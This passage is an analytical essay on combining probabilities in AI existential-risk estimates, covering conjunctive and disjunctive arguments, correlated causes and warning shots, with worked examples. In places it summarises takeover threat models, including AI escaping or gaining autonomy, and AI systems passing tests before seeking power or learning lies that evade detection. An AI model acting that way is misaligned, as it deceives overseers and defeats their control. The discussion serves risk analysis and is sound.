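The best defense of a high estimate uses only the most likely single failure, without multiplying probabilities. Ruin is at least as likely as that failure, however the failures are correlated. Suppose someone thinks researchers have only a 10% chance of noticing every lethal problem in time, and that missing one is fatal. Ruin is then at least 90% likely, and the other requirements can only raise that figure. This minimum doesn't depend on how many other requirements there are, so critics can concentrate on the requirement to notice every lethal problem.

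A list of failures is also probably incomplete. Harms argues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the story in which humans stay in power could fail in many ways, and that people should doubt they have found them all. Even if the vast majority of very powerful systems are aligned, a single power-hungry one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life. People might also lose their influence gradually because they can't compete. Overlooked failures add to the risk, though perhaps only slightly if they share causes with those already listed.

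A long list of ways to fail also doesn't protect against the possibility that the whole model is wrong. A commenter on Soares's post is very confident that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine in the next century, and could list dozens of ways such a machine might fail. But that confidence comes from the laws of physics, which rule out even designs nobody has imagined. Nothing comparable rules out surviving AGI. Progress in AI might have stalled for decades, strict regulation might arrive in time, or alignment might turn out to be easy. Someone who replied gave these probabilities of less than 5%, 10% and 10% respectively. The chance of at least one can't exceed their sum, so it is less than 25% however they are correlated. Both people agreed that a probability of ruin above 50% could be reasonable, but not that one above 95% could be.

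Another commenter points out that Soares's model assumes, without stating it, that if alignment fails, the resulting AI will defeat humanity. The commenter thinks this is fairly unlikely for an early system. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, answers that human intelligence is a low bar. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go better than any human in about three days, although people had studied the game for some 2,500 years. Go is a closed game with fixed rules, and Bensinger accepts that the example strongly suggests, but does not prove, that human ability is also a low bar in science and engineering.

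The argument therefore also depends on the claim that any one failure is enough. With ten independent requirements at 80%, at least one fails 89% of the time. If failure leads to catastrophe only 80% of the time, however many requirements fail, the risk drops to 71%. With the two worlds, it drops from 59% to 47%. Adding more possible failures to the list can never raise the risk above 80%.

### Many chances at the same disaster

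Some disjunctive arguments need no list of different failures, because they count repeated chances of the same one. The forum post that treats each AI project as a separate route breaks the risk from the first AGI project into four steps:

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| The AI pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if misaligned | 35% |
| Its developers fail to align it | 25% |
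| It gets access to resources in the outside world | 75% |
| It is powerful enough to cause doom | 80% |

These multiply to 5.25%. The post's author also tries much more pessimistic figures of 65, 85, 85 and 95%, which still give less than 50% for the first project. But there will probably be many projects, and humanity has to survive them all. The author puts the overall risk at about 25%.

If each project carried an independent 5.25% risk, about five projects would produce that total, and fifty would produce 93%. The author expects a very large number of AGIs, and the post mentions two possible reasons the total isn't higher. The projects' outcomes may be highly correlated, and later projects should be safer because developers will have had practice and can get help from AI systems that are already aligned.

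Either explanation alone could account for a total of about 25%. If the first project has a 5.25% risk and each later one is a fifth less dangerous than the one before, the total is about 23% even for an endless series of independent projects. Or suppose alignment methods have a serious flaw in only a quarter of possible worlds, where each project has a 21% chance of ending in doom, and projects are safe in the rest. The first project then has the same 5.25% risk, and the total after fifty projects is almost exactly 25%.

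The two explanations differ in what people should learn from surviving. If the flaw is either present or absent, getting through five projects lowers its probability from 25% to about 9%. If outcomes are independent and the danger falls at a known rate, the first five successes give no reason to revise the estimated risk of the sixth project, although that risk is lower than the first project's was.

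Cappelen and colleagues make a similar argument about time. To survive for thousands of years, humanity would have to keep the risk extremely low across many different AI systems, in different places and under different kinds of oversight. They write that small risks tend to accumulate unless perfectly correlated. An independent risk of 0.1% per year adds up to 63% over a thousand years and 95% over three thousand.

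Risks that are less than perfectly correlated do usually accumulate in the sense that the total rises, but it doesn't have to rise toward certainty. In the example of the possible flaw, the total never passes 25%, even though the projects aren't perfectly correlated (some of them succeed even in the dangerous worlds). If every project has the same unknown risk p, the chance of surviving n projects is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the possible values of p. As n grows, this average approaches the probability that p is zero.

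The total from independent risks can level off too, if the risks shrink fast enough. If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total never exceeds about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues respond that they expect each new capability to open a dangerous period before safety methods catch up. If systems ever became perfectly safe, developers would use that as a reason to build more powerful ones. One such period per century, each with a 2% risk, would add up to about 45% over three thousand years. This is a better argument than the remark about perfect correlation because it gives a reason why the risk wouldn't fade. It still assumes that people learn little from one dangerous period that helps them in the next.

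Engineers often describe reliability in "nines", so 99.9% has one more nine than 99%. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research (2022)* applies this to existential catastrophe using an assumption it describes as simplistic, that the disaster strikes at a constant average rate. An extra nine then makes the disaster ten times less likely in any short period, and civilization lasts ten times longer on average. Civilization would last an average of a hundred years at a risk of 1% per year, and a thousand years at 0.1%.

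People don't know the annual risk of catastrophe, so their estimates for different years are correlated. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. The average is 0.505%, and using that figure for every year gives humanity a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. Calculating the chance separately for each level of risk and then averaging the results gives 45%, nearly all of which comes from the 0.01% case.

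The series of chances for catastrophe might end at some point, and Casper argues in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* (transformative AI) that it must if AI is to go well. Ending it would take a regime for controlling such AI that is exclusive, benevolent, stable and successful at alignment, which Casper thinks may be very hard to achieve. All four properties are necessary, so if they tend to go together, assuming they are independent would underestimate the chance of getting such a regime.

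### Lists of different routes

If there are fifty projects, there are fifty chances for one to fail. The number of routes to catastrophe on a list, however, depends partly on how finely the author divides them.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of a longer chapter, Sotala (2018) tries to move away from the standard story in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics rightly object that many details of such a specific story could be wrong. Sotala replies that most of the details have alternatives. An AI does not have to be better than people at everything if it is good enough at something like biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulation. It does not have to escape if its owners release it to make money, or keep it confined but always follow its advice.

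Sotala's scenarios pick one option from each of several categories, such as how the AI becomes capable, how it gains autonomy, and how many AIs there are. In "the classic takeover", a single AI rapidly improves itself and escapes. In "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to many AIs because it is profitable. The options are alternatives within a step, and a disaster still requires every step. If three ways of gaining autonomy have a 20% chance each, adding the second and third raises the chance of autonomy from 20% to 49% if they are independent, or to 60% if no two can happen together. If everything else the disaster requires has a 10% chance once the AI is autonomous, the chance of disaster rises from 2% to about 5% or 6%. Some of Sotala's scenarios fall short of existential catastrophe, because he counts disasters that kill ten million people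 or more.

*The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, which Wei Dai started in 2019 and Daniel Kokotajlo later helped maintain, has a longer list of nearly thirty entries. They include wrongly specified goals, coding errors, a small group imposing its values on everyone else, and narrow AI that makes weapons of mass destruction much cheaper. Dai wanted to emphasize how disjunctive the risk is, but warns that the list isn't fully disjunctive because some entries are causes or subcategories of others. For example, poor global coordination (the second entry) leads to too little time for safety work (the first).

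Treating the sources of risk on such a list as independent produces a high estimate of catastrophe. If 29 independent sources each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 77%. If the 29 entries describe only six distinct dangers, also independent and with a 5% chance each, the figure is 26%. Kokotajlo later suggested replacing the list with a gigantic Venn diagram, which would show the overlaps. Its areas would have to be proportional to the probabilities for readers to get a total from it.

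*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes misalignment, misuse, organizational failures and competitive pressure as pathways that can overlap and affect each other, but offers no formula for combining them. It also divides existential outcomes into those that involve a sudden civilization-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as a slow and permanent loss of human influence. The probabilities of these two groups can be added, even if they share causes, because a single future can't belong to both.

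### Whether the choice of split matters

Some people consider the debate unhelpful because any event can be described either as a set of steps that must all hold or as a set of alternatives. The critic with the four-step estimate makes this point, then uses both forms. An event that requires ten steps, each 99% likely, is still about 90% likely, so calling an argument "conjunctive" doesn't show whether its conclusion is improbable.

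Real forecasters get different totals from different correct splits of the same argument, because each split requires different estimates and their estimates aren't perfectly consistent. If someone gives each of Soares's fifteen requirements 80% and treats them as independent, the chance of survival is 3.5%. If the same person instead estimates three groups of five, they may well give each group 50% rather than the 33% implied by independence, because they notice that people who can solve one problem in a group can probably solve the others. Multiplying the three group estimates gives 12.5%. This accounts for the correlation within each group without a separate estimate of it, but still leaves out any correlation between groups.

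Asking about competence first, and then about the requirements, would also capture that. But the answer is only as good as the person's judgment of something as vague as "competence". A finer split can be better if it asks about things people know more about.

The same choice arises when estimating risk over time. In a LessWrong exchange about an AI system that might become dangerous, one person recommends estimating the chance that it ever does, because people have better intuitions about that than about the risk per second. The other replies that the risk per second still matters, since people might run the system only briefly, and some systems would become dangerous only after a very long time. Both are right, but only the per-second method requires an assumption about how the risk in one second relates to the risk in the next.

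An author can't list possibilities that nobody has thought of, but can make a list complete by definition by adding a category for "everything else". Dung objects that this doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it. Cappelen and colleagues don't regard their four survival stories as the only correct division, and expect others to refine it.

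The model with four safety layers and Soares's model make different claims about what leads to catastrophe. A reader who finds moderate numbers reasonable could give each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing and each of Soares's ten requirements an 80% chance of being met. Even if these figures are conditional, and so already account for correlation, the first model puts catastrophe at 6% and the second at 89%. In the first, good oversight can save humanity after alignment has failed, while in the second a failure of alignment is usually fatal. The reader has to decide which of these is true before asking how the failures are correlated.

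## What makes premises rise and fall together

If premises are positively correlated, assuming independence makes a chain of them look too unlikely and a list of alternatives look too likely. Both errors reverse if the correlation is negative. Most critics of multiplied estimates assume positive correlation, usually because they have a shared cause in mind. Three proposed causes come up repeatedly: how hard alignment is, how strongly developers compete, and how competent institutions are.

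### The difficulty of alignment

If alignment is hard, developers are more likely to build misaligned systems, their tests are less likely to expose the problem, and AI systems meant to monitor other AI systems are less trustworthy. These are all steps in one route to catastrophe, in which AI takes power. Carlsmith notes that the ease of alignment can also correlate the safety of different developers' systems, even if the developers never coordinate. This correlation is probably strongest when alignment is so easy that nearly every project succeeds or so hard that nearly every project fails. In between, the outcome depends on how careful each developer is, which varies.

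But difficulty can also discourage people from deploying AI if the misalignment is obvious. Carlsmith points out that people would mostly stop flying if planes crashed all the time. Similarly, companies would struggle to sell house-cleaning robots if nobody could give them the right goals. He worries more about systems that behave well in every test and seek power later, because developers have strong reasons to deploy them. So the sign of the correlation between "alignment is hard" and "somebody deploys a misaligned system" depends on whether the failures show up before deployment.

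If AI systems are hard to align, deliberate misuse becomes a less likely route to catastrophe, because people can't carry out a plan with a system they can't control.

### Competitive pressure

A company that expects a rival to build a powerful AI system first has more reason to build one itself, less time to test it, and more reason to deploy it despite doubts. Carlsmith describes how this can escalate, as each developer accepts more risk to keep up with the others. Competition also makes it harder to correct a failure afterwards. If safe methods are expensive, cautious people may have to use weaker systems to contain dangerous ones.

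Competition can also remove the most useful backups. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification, the expensive techniques with the fewest general weaknesses. Competition would then make failure more likely and leave companies with the cheaper techniques, which tend to fail together.

Competition also links different routes to catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that races between companies or states increase every kind of risk, including AI takeover and catastrophic misuse. They expect that slowing a race, requiring outside risk assessments, or making developers liable for harm would often reduce both.

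A race doesn't always have these effects, though. Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, yet Carlsmith sees no race to the bottom on safety among them, possibly because regulation and legal liability prevent it. The effect of competition may therefore depend on institutions.

### The competence of institutions

Competent institutions could ban dangerous research, enforce safety rules, catch terrorists and stop officials from abusing AI. Incompetence would therefore make several steps in the misalignment route more likely at once, along with catastrophe from misuse or concentrated power. This is why Soares treats humanity's competence as the factor that could defeat his whole argument.

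*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, describes one such shared weakness as an "enforcement gap", in which harm is visible but no authority acts. Its example includes the delegated oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX, AI reporting rules without real authority, an executive order that the US government rescinded in 2025, and incidents of AI misuse that nobody punished. The benchmark maps this gap to both malicious use and failures of AI systems. This classification of mechanisms makes a common cause plausible, but it doesn't measure how often the two kinds of harm occur together.

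Competence also affects some routes to catastrophe more than others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social conditions matter more for misuse than for a sudden takeover, because institutions cannot restrain a system that can overpower humanity once somebody has released it. Institutions can still influence whether anyone releases such a system, and they matter a great deal if people lose control gradually.

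Competence may not be one thing, either. Soares uses the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments are incompetent, while Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, contrasts the quick reaction to the pandemic with the slow reaction to climate change. Both can be right, since a government can act fast and still make bad decisions. Barak also notes that the US executive branch has adapted to AI faster than Congress and the courts. An executive that uses AI well may be better at preventing terrorism but also better at escaping the checks on its power, so this kind of competence would make one route to catastrophe less likely and another more likely.

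One failure can also weaken the institutions that would have to deal with the next. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a hypothetical 2040 in which AI-generated misinformation has made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these disruptions is an existential catastrophe by itself, but together they leave society so fragile that a modest shock could cause an irreversible collapse. The positive correlation here comes partly from one failure causing another. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how strong this effect would be.

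### Warning shots

An early failure can also make later ones less likely. A *warning shot* is an AI accident or near-accident that falls short of an existential catastrophe but alarms people into acting. Carlsmith expects that serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws, international agreements, and perhaps even bans that would seem unrealistic in calmer times.

According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers can't blame it on some feature that is easy to fix. But large accidents are less likely to happen than small ones. In other fields, deaths and accidents have had mixed effects on whether a technology survives. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and a few nuclear accidents made it much harder to build reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year and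 air pollution kills about seven million, and nobody has banned cars or most of the devices that pollute.

An accident also brings bad news, because it is evidence that alignment is hard. Whether it makes a later catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the response outweighs that news. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and consider the chances of an early accident and of a later loss of control if nobody responds to the accident:

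| | Early accident | Later loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 60% | 50% |
| Alignment is easy | 20% | 10% |

Suppose also that the two events are independent once we know whether alignment is hard. An accident then raises the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 75%. If nobody responds to an accident, the chance of a later loss of control is 40% after an accident and 23% without one, so the two events are positively correlated.

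If people respond by halving the later risk, it falls from 40% to 20%, slightly less than the 23% without an accident. The correlation is now negative, so the errors from assuming independence have changed direction. That assumption now gives 8.8% for both events instead of the correct 8%, and 53.2% for at least one instead of 54%. Both errors are small because halving the later risk is only slightly more than the cut of about 42% needed to cancel out the bad news.

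*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, suggests that people would not respond that strongly to a warning shot. In the model, a disaster harms a developer equally whether it leads the race or follows, so a warning shot that makes disaster look worse gives nobody a reason to slow down. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning even speeds up the race. The model allows for a warning severe enough to make governments change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for harm. Its conclusion about smaller warnings depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

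Carlsmith has other reasons for doubt. Developers may fix the behavior they saw without fixing its cause, so that a system they penalize for lying learns to tell only lies they won't detect. More capable systems may cause fewer visible incidents because they know what people are looking for, which would make the problem seem solved. The warning may also come too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models, and that nobody may notice when this happens. An accident could substantially reduce the later risk if it came before that point, but after it the accident would mostly just be evidence of danger.

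### What recent incidents show

Self-driving cars provide some evidence of quick responses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 17 events in that industry, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions, and compared a measure of risk, based on incident reports, for the six months before and after each. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. But the effects of regulation are unclear. The measure fell after the US government's first policy on self-driving cars in 2016 and rose after its second in 2017, and neither change was statistically significant.

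The study found no comparable self-regulation after releases of the generative AI used to make deepfakes. It attributes the difference to who controls the technology, since a few identifiable companies operate self-driving cars, while anonymous users around the world make deepfakes. If that is right, warning shots should work better for AI that a few companies run on their own computers than for models that anyone can download. But a company pausing its tests is a much smaller response than a worldwide ban on a profitable technology.

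Even the legal consequences of ordinary incidents are poorly understood. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that earlier research rarely checked whether harm from a deployed AI system triggers specific regulatory obligations, and begins to check this by matching incidents to provisions in several sets of rules. This matching would show which existing duties apply, but to estimate the correlation, researchers would also need to know how often incidents lead to new restrictions and how much those restrictions reduce later risk.

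### The Crucial Scenario

If accidents can lead to a ban, preventing accidents can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with their Crucial Scenario. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI from becoming more powerful. In 2040, developers release a stronger system, which gets around the same technology and destroys humanity.

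Suppose the safeguard has an 80% chance of working in 2030. If it works, there is a 10% chance of a ban, and if it fails and the city is lost, there is a 60% chance. The chance that the safeguard fails and no ban follows is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. The overall chance of no ban is 80%, so treating the two failures as independent would give 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The actual chance is lower because the two failures are negatively correlated.

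A catastrophe can happen in 2040 even if the safeguard works in 2030. Suppose the later system has a 30% chance of destroying humanity if there is no ban. The risk is then 27% if the early safeguard works but only 12% if it fails, because a failure makes a ban more likely. Estimates of whether the oversight layer will succeed therefore need to consider whether it will keep working against stronger systems, since one that works for ten years and then lets a catastrophe through has still failed.

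The scenario also depends on people ignoring an alarming near miss. Cappelen and colleagues think a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. If the chance of a ban after the foiled attack were 50% instead of 10%, the later risk would be 15%, close to the 12% that follows the loss of the city. They also say their argument doesn't mean people should let any particular accident happen, since preventing it avoids harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They suggest "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or near-accident into support for a ban. This would keep some of the benefit of a warning without giving up any safeguards.

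### Trade-offs between routes

A measure that closes off one route to catastrophe can open another. If only governments and trusted companies have advanced models, as in Barak's example, terrorists can't easily use them, but neither can the journalists, citizens and public bodies that are supposed to check those in power. Wide access makes it easier for all of them to use the models.

This trade-off barely changes the total risk in a simple example. Suppose governments are equally likely to choose tight or loose control. Misuse has a 5% chance under tight control and 15% under loose control, while a seizure of power has a 15% chance under tight control and 5% under loose control. Each has a 10% chance overall. If the two are independent under each policy, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19.25%, compared with 19% if they were independent overall. The chance of both falls from 1%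 to 0.75%, but that matters little if one catastrophe would be about as bad as two.

The trade-off doesn't hold everywhere, either. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, so giving more people access could reduce both misuse and the concentration of power. Tight control can also make a different kind of disaster more likely. In one of his scenarios, a terrorist attack that used AI leads a panicked US government to restrict new models to national security and the companies' own research. China starts its own secret program, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. The response to the attack thus raises the risk of war, whereas people hope a warning shot will reduce later risks.

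The tension between alignment and misuse may be stronger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that techniques for making AI do what people want also help people who want to do harm. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, there is a 40% chance of an AI takeover and no chance of catastrophic misuse. If it succeeds, these chances are reversed. Each catastrophe then has a 20% chance overall, and the chance of either is 40%. Treating the two as independent would give only 36%.

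Real cases are unlikely to divide so neatly. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, partial alignment could make a system controllable enough for misuse without making a takeover much less likely. It might also prevent a takeover without making the system obedient enough for misuse. A race between developers would increase both risks, which works against the negative correlation from alignment. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger. Dung and Mai knew of no work before 2025 dedicated to even the narrower question of which alignment techniques fail together, and their own answer is theoretical.

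### When one catastrophe prevents another

Some routes to catastrophe exclude each other because the first to happen makes the others impossible. If an engineered virus kills everyone in 2035, no AI can take over from humanity in 2040. A lesser catastrophe may not rule out the others, since people living under a dictator could still lose control to AI later.

Whether this causes an error depends on what a forecaster's probabilities mean. Suppose each of two routes has a 30% chance of destroying humanity *if the other doesn't do so first*, and the two are otherwise independent. The formula for independent events correctly gives the chance that one of them does as 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Adding the two figures would give 60%, which is too high.

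Suppose the forecaster instead estimates the chance that each route *actually* destroys humanity. If the two routes are equally likely to come first in cases where both would have happened, each has a 25.5% chance. Only one route can be the one that destroys humanity, so the total risk is the sum of the two chances, again 51%. Treating them as independent gives only 44.5%. Forecasters who list routes should therefore say which kind of probability they are using.

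Dangers unrelated to AI raise the same issue. Cappelen and colleagues suggest calculating the chance that anything destroys humanity, then subtracting the chance that something other than AI does. They add that advanced AI may make other kinds of destruction less likely. In that case, powerful AI would increase one danger and reduce others, for instance by helping people stop a natural pandemic.

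### Why negative correlation has narrower limits

A common cause can make any number of premises more likely at once, but many premises can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. If a fact makes A more likely and both B and C less likely, it tends to make B and C true or false together.

There is an exact limit for n events that are equally likely and equally correlated. Let v be the variance of each event, which is p(1 − p) for an event of probability p, and let ρ be the correlation coefficient of each pair. The variance of the number of events that happen is then

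n × v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A variance can't be negative, so ρ can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). This lower limit is −1 for two events, −0.25 for five and about −0.05 for twenty. The upper limit is 1 for any number of events.

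## What happens when each of several routes has several steps

Many premises can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, so larger models mostly involve positive correlation. Its effect is easy to predict for a single chain of steps or a simple list of alternatives. But many accounts of AI catastrophe describe several routes with several steps each, and catastrophe happens if every step of at least one route occurs. In these accounts, positive correlation among the steps of a route raises the total risk, while positive correlation between routes lowers it.

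### One common cause behind every step

The example of a good and a bad world extends easily to this case. The two worlds are equally likely, and each step has an 80% chance in the bad world and a 20% chance in the good one. Every route has three steps of its own, which are independent within each world. A given route therefore completes 51.2% of the time in the bad world and 0.8% of the time in the good one. With k routes, the total risk is

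P(at least one route) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.488ᵏ − 0.5 × 0.992ᵏ

Someone who treats every step as independent gives each step 50% and each route 12.5%, for a total of 1 − 0.875ᵏ.

In a case between these two, each route has its own good or bad world, so its steps are correlated with each other but not with the steps of other routes. The total is then 1 − 0.74ᵏ.

| Routes | All steps independent | Correlation within routes only | One common cause for everything |
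|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 45.2% | 38.9% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 77.8% | 50.6% |
| 6 | 55.1% | 83.6% | 51.7% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 95.1% | 53.8% |

With two routes, correlation within the routes adds about 22 percentage points to the estimated risk, and correlation between them subtracts only 6. With ten routes, correlation within them still adds about 21 points, but correlation between them subtracts 41. Assuming independence understates the risk if there are up to five routes and overstates it if there are six or more.

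Extra routes soon add little to the correlated estimate. In the bad world, catastrophe is already almost certain with five routes, and in the good world each new route adds less than a percentage point. The total therefore stays slightly above 50%, the probability of the bad world, while the estimate that assumes independence keeps rising toward 100%.

### How general the threshold is

The threshold between five and six routes depends on the numbers in this example. Other numbers can move it a long way:

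| Steps per route | Chance of each step in the bad and good worlds | Chance of the bad world | Independence first overstates the risk at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% and 20% | 50% | 3 routes |
| 3 | 80% and 20% | 50% | 6 routes |
| 4 | 80% and 20% | 50% | 11 routes |
| 5 | 80% and 20% | 50% | 23 routes |
| 3 | 60% and 40% | 50% | 6 routes |
| 3 | 95% and 5% | 50% | 6 routes |
| 3 | 40% and 10% | 50% | 44 routes |
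| 3 | 80% and 20% | 10% | 11 routes |

Longer routes and less likely steps both raise the threshold. The strength of the common cause doesn't change the threshold in the three-step rows where each step has a 50% chance overall, but it does change the size of the error. With ten routes, assuming independence gives a total of 73.7%. The correct total is 69.8% if each step has a 60% chance in one world and a 40% chance in the other, and 50.1% if those chances are 95% and 5%.

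Jensen's inequality explains most of this pattern. If all steps have the same probability p, and each of k routes has n steps, the independent total is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ. As a function of p, this is an S-shaped curve for two or more routes of two or more steps. It is convex while p is small, so uncertainty about p raises the average, and it bends the other way once p is large, so the same uncertainty lowers the average. The bend comes where

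pⁿ = (n − 1) / (nk − 1)

For routes with three steps of 50% each, pⁿ is 1/8, and the formula puts the threshold at 5.67 routes. The formula is exact only for a weak common cause, which moves p slightly up or down. A strong common cause can shift the threshold. In the table, it shifts the threshold for four-step routes from the formula's 12.25 to between ten and eleven.

The formula also gives a rough test that doesn't require counting routes. At the bend, the total calculated by assuming independence is never below 39%. So if the steps are about equally likely and the common cause is weak, an estimate that assumes independence is probably too low if it is below 39%. With many routes, it is probably too high if it is above 63%.

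But the test fails if the bad world is unlikely and very different from the good one. In the last row of the table, assuming independence starts to overstate the risk when the total is only about 18%. Most of that risk comes from a world that has a 10% chance of being real, where a few routes are enough to make catastrophe likely.

The threshold also applies only if one cause affects every route. Ten routes might instead belong to two families of five, one depending on how hard alignment is and the other on how competent institutions are. If those two facts are independent, the total risk is 75.6%, compared with 73.7% if all the steps are independent. Assuming that all the steps are independent therefore understates the risk again, even though there are still ten routes. The same is true for any number of separate families of five, because the assumption understates the risk from each family.

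A single cause can also push two routes in opposite directions, as successful alignment may do with AI takeover and misuse. If each step of one route has an 80% chance in the world where each step of the other has a 20% chance, the total chance of catastrophe from the two routes is 51.6%. That is more than twice the 23.4% under independence, because correlation within each route and negative correlation between the routes both raise the total.

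### Which probabilities stay fixed

These comparisons keep the marginal probability of each *step* at 50% and let correlation change the probability of each route. That is the right comparison for an author who estimated the probability of each step separately and then multiplied the estimates.

Carlsmith and others who multiply conditional probabilities have already accounted for correlation within a route, at least in principle. They start from the probability of the whole route, which is 26% in the two-worlds example. If they then treat the routes as independent, they get 45.2% for two routes and 95.1% for ten, when the correct totals are 38.9% and 53.8%. There is no threshold in their case, because positive correlation between two routes with fixed probabilities can only lower the total. The same holds for more than two routes if the routes are associated, though positive correlation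 between each pair isn't quite enough to guarantee it.

Two people can disagree about whether assuming independence understates the risk and both be right, if one is thinking of independence between steps and the other of independence between routes.

Ord's book *The Precipice* considers how whole risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and unaligned AI, combine. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a red-teaming exercise, calls this part of the mathematics very solid but questions the probabilities that go into it, since these rest on intuition and expert opinion about events that have never happened. That criticism applies just as much to estimates for separate routes within AI risk.

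Ord also points out that the effects of combining risks get stronger as the total risk rises. For example, removing one risk does less good if the others are likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. A common cause reduces the benefit much further. With ten routes, closing one lowers the total from 73.7% to 69.9% if all steps are independent, but only from 53.8% to 53.4% if they share a cause. In the shared-cause case, keeping all ten routes but reducing the chance of the bad world from 50% to 40% would lower the total from 53.8% to 44.6%.

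### How large the two errors can be

As with single events, ignoring correlation can make the total for k routes too high by at most a factor of k, but can make the estimate for a chain too low by a much larger factor.

If there are k routes to catastrophe, each has n steps, and every step has probability p, we can bound the total probability of catastrophe. When the steps are associated, which rules out negative correlation, the total lies between pⁿ and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

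| Model | Lowest total | All steps independent | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes of three steps, each 50% | 12.5% | 23.4% | 75% |
| Ten routes of three steps, each 50% | 12.5% | 73.7% | 99.9% |
| Two routes of three steps, each 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Ten routes of three steps, each 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 65.1% |

The total probability of catastrophe is lowest if all the routes depend on the same three independent facts, because then there is only one route. It is highest if the steps within each route always come true together and the routes are independent of each other. So even if we know that all the correlations are positive, we can't tell whether an estimate that assumes independence is too low or too high.

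When the steps are unlikely, assuming independence can understate the risk by a much larger factor than it can overstate it. In the last row, it could overstate the risk by a factor of ten or understate it by a factor of 65. A moderate common cause can produce a large understatement. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bad world where each step has a 40% chance, and each step has a 2.5% chance otherwise. The marginal probability of a step is still 10%, but the total for ten routes is 9.7%, nearly ten times the independent figure, even though the same cause connects all the routes.

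This is probably the best argument for the popular view that assuming independence understates the risk. It applies to estimates that multiply small marginal probabilities, and much less to estimates that condition each step on the earlier ones.

### A premise that every route needs

Routes often share a step. Nearly all accounts of AI catastrophe require somebody to build very capable AI, for instance. The simplest way to deal with this is to estimate the shared premise once:

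P(catastrophe) = P(shared premise) × P(at least one route | shared premise)

Both paths in the formula from *The Economics of p(doom)* start with transformative AI and an AI takeover, so p₁p₂ is a common factor. The other factor is p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄, the probability that the AI is either misaligned or aligned but not corrigible. These two cases can't both be true, so their probabilities can be added without any assumption about correlation.

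Forgetting that a premise is shared may not do much harm. Imagine two routes that each have the 5.1% probability of Carlsmith's chain, both of which require his first premise, that building APS systems becomes possible and affordable (65%). If that premise is true, each route has a 7.9% chance. If the routes are otherwise independent, the total is

0.65 × (1 − 0.921²) = 9.9%

Treating the routes as completely independent gives 10.0%. The difference is small because the two routes would rarely both complete anyway, and because the shared premise is fairly likely.

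Sharing the less likely premises matters more. This is what happens to the total if the two routes have more and more of Carlsmith's premises in common:

| Premises the two routes share | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| The first | 9.9% |
| The first two | 9.8% |
| The first three | 9.0% |
| The first four | 8.3% |
| The first five | 5.4% |
| All six | 5.1% |

The biggest drop comes with the fifth premise, that the damage grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power. Carlsmith considers an existential catastrophe 95% likely once that has happened, so a second route from there to catastrophe adds almost nothing to the probability.

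A shared premise also matters more as the number of routes grows, because the total probability can never exceed that of the premise. Fifty such routes would give a total of 92.8% if they were independent, but 63.9% if they all needed the first premise.

### Adding misuse to the 2.6% estimate

Bentham's Bulldog's five-stage estimate of 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. Harms reports that the blogger gives misuse a probability of 8%, and objects that humanity is equally doomed whether the cause is a mistake or a person who meant to do harm. Harms is right if the question is about AI catastrophe as a whole, and the 2.6% is then only a small part of the answer.

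The total depends on how the two routes are related:

| Relation between misalignment and misuse | Total |
|---|---|
| Misalignment causes catastrophe only in cases where misuse would too | 8% |
| Independent | 10.4% |
| Never both | 10.6% |

Leaving out misuse understates the total by a factor of at least three, while getting the correlation wrong changes it by at most 2.6 percentage points. When time is limited, it therefore makes sense to look for missing routes before estimating how the listed ones are correlated.

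If the blogger's estimates are right, the true figure is probably near the upper end of the table. People can't easily misuse a system they can't control, so the two routes are close to mutually exclusive. Both routes share the premise that somebody builds such AI, but the blogger puts its probability at 90%, so it creates very little correlation.

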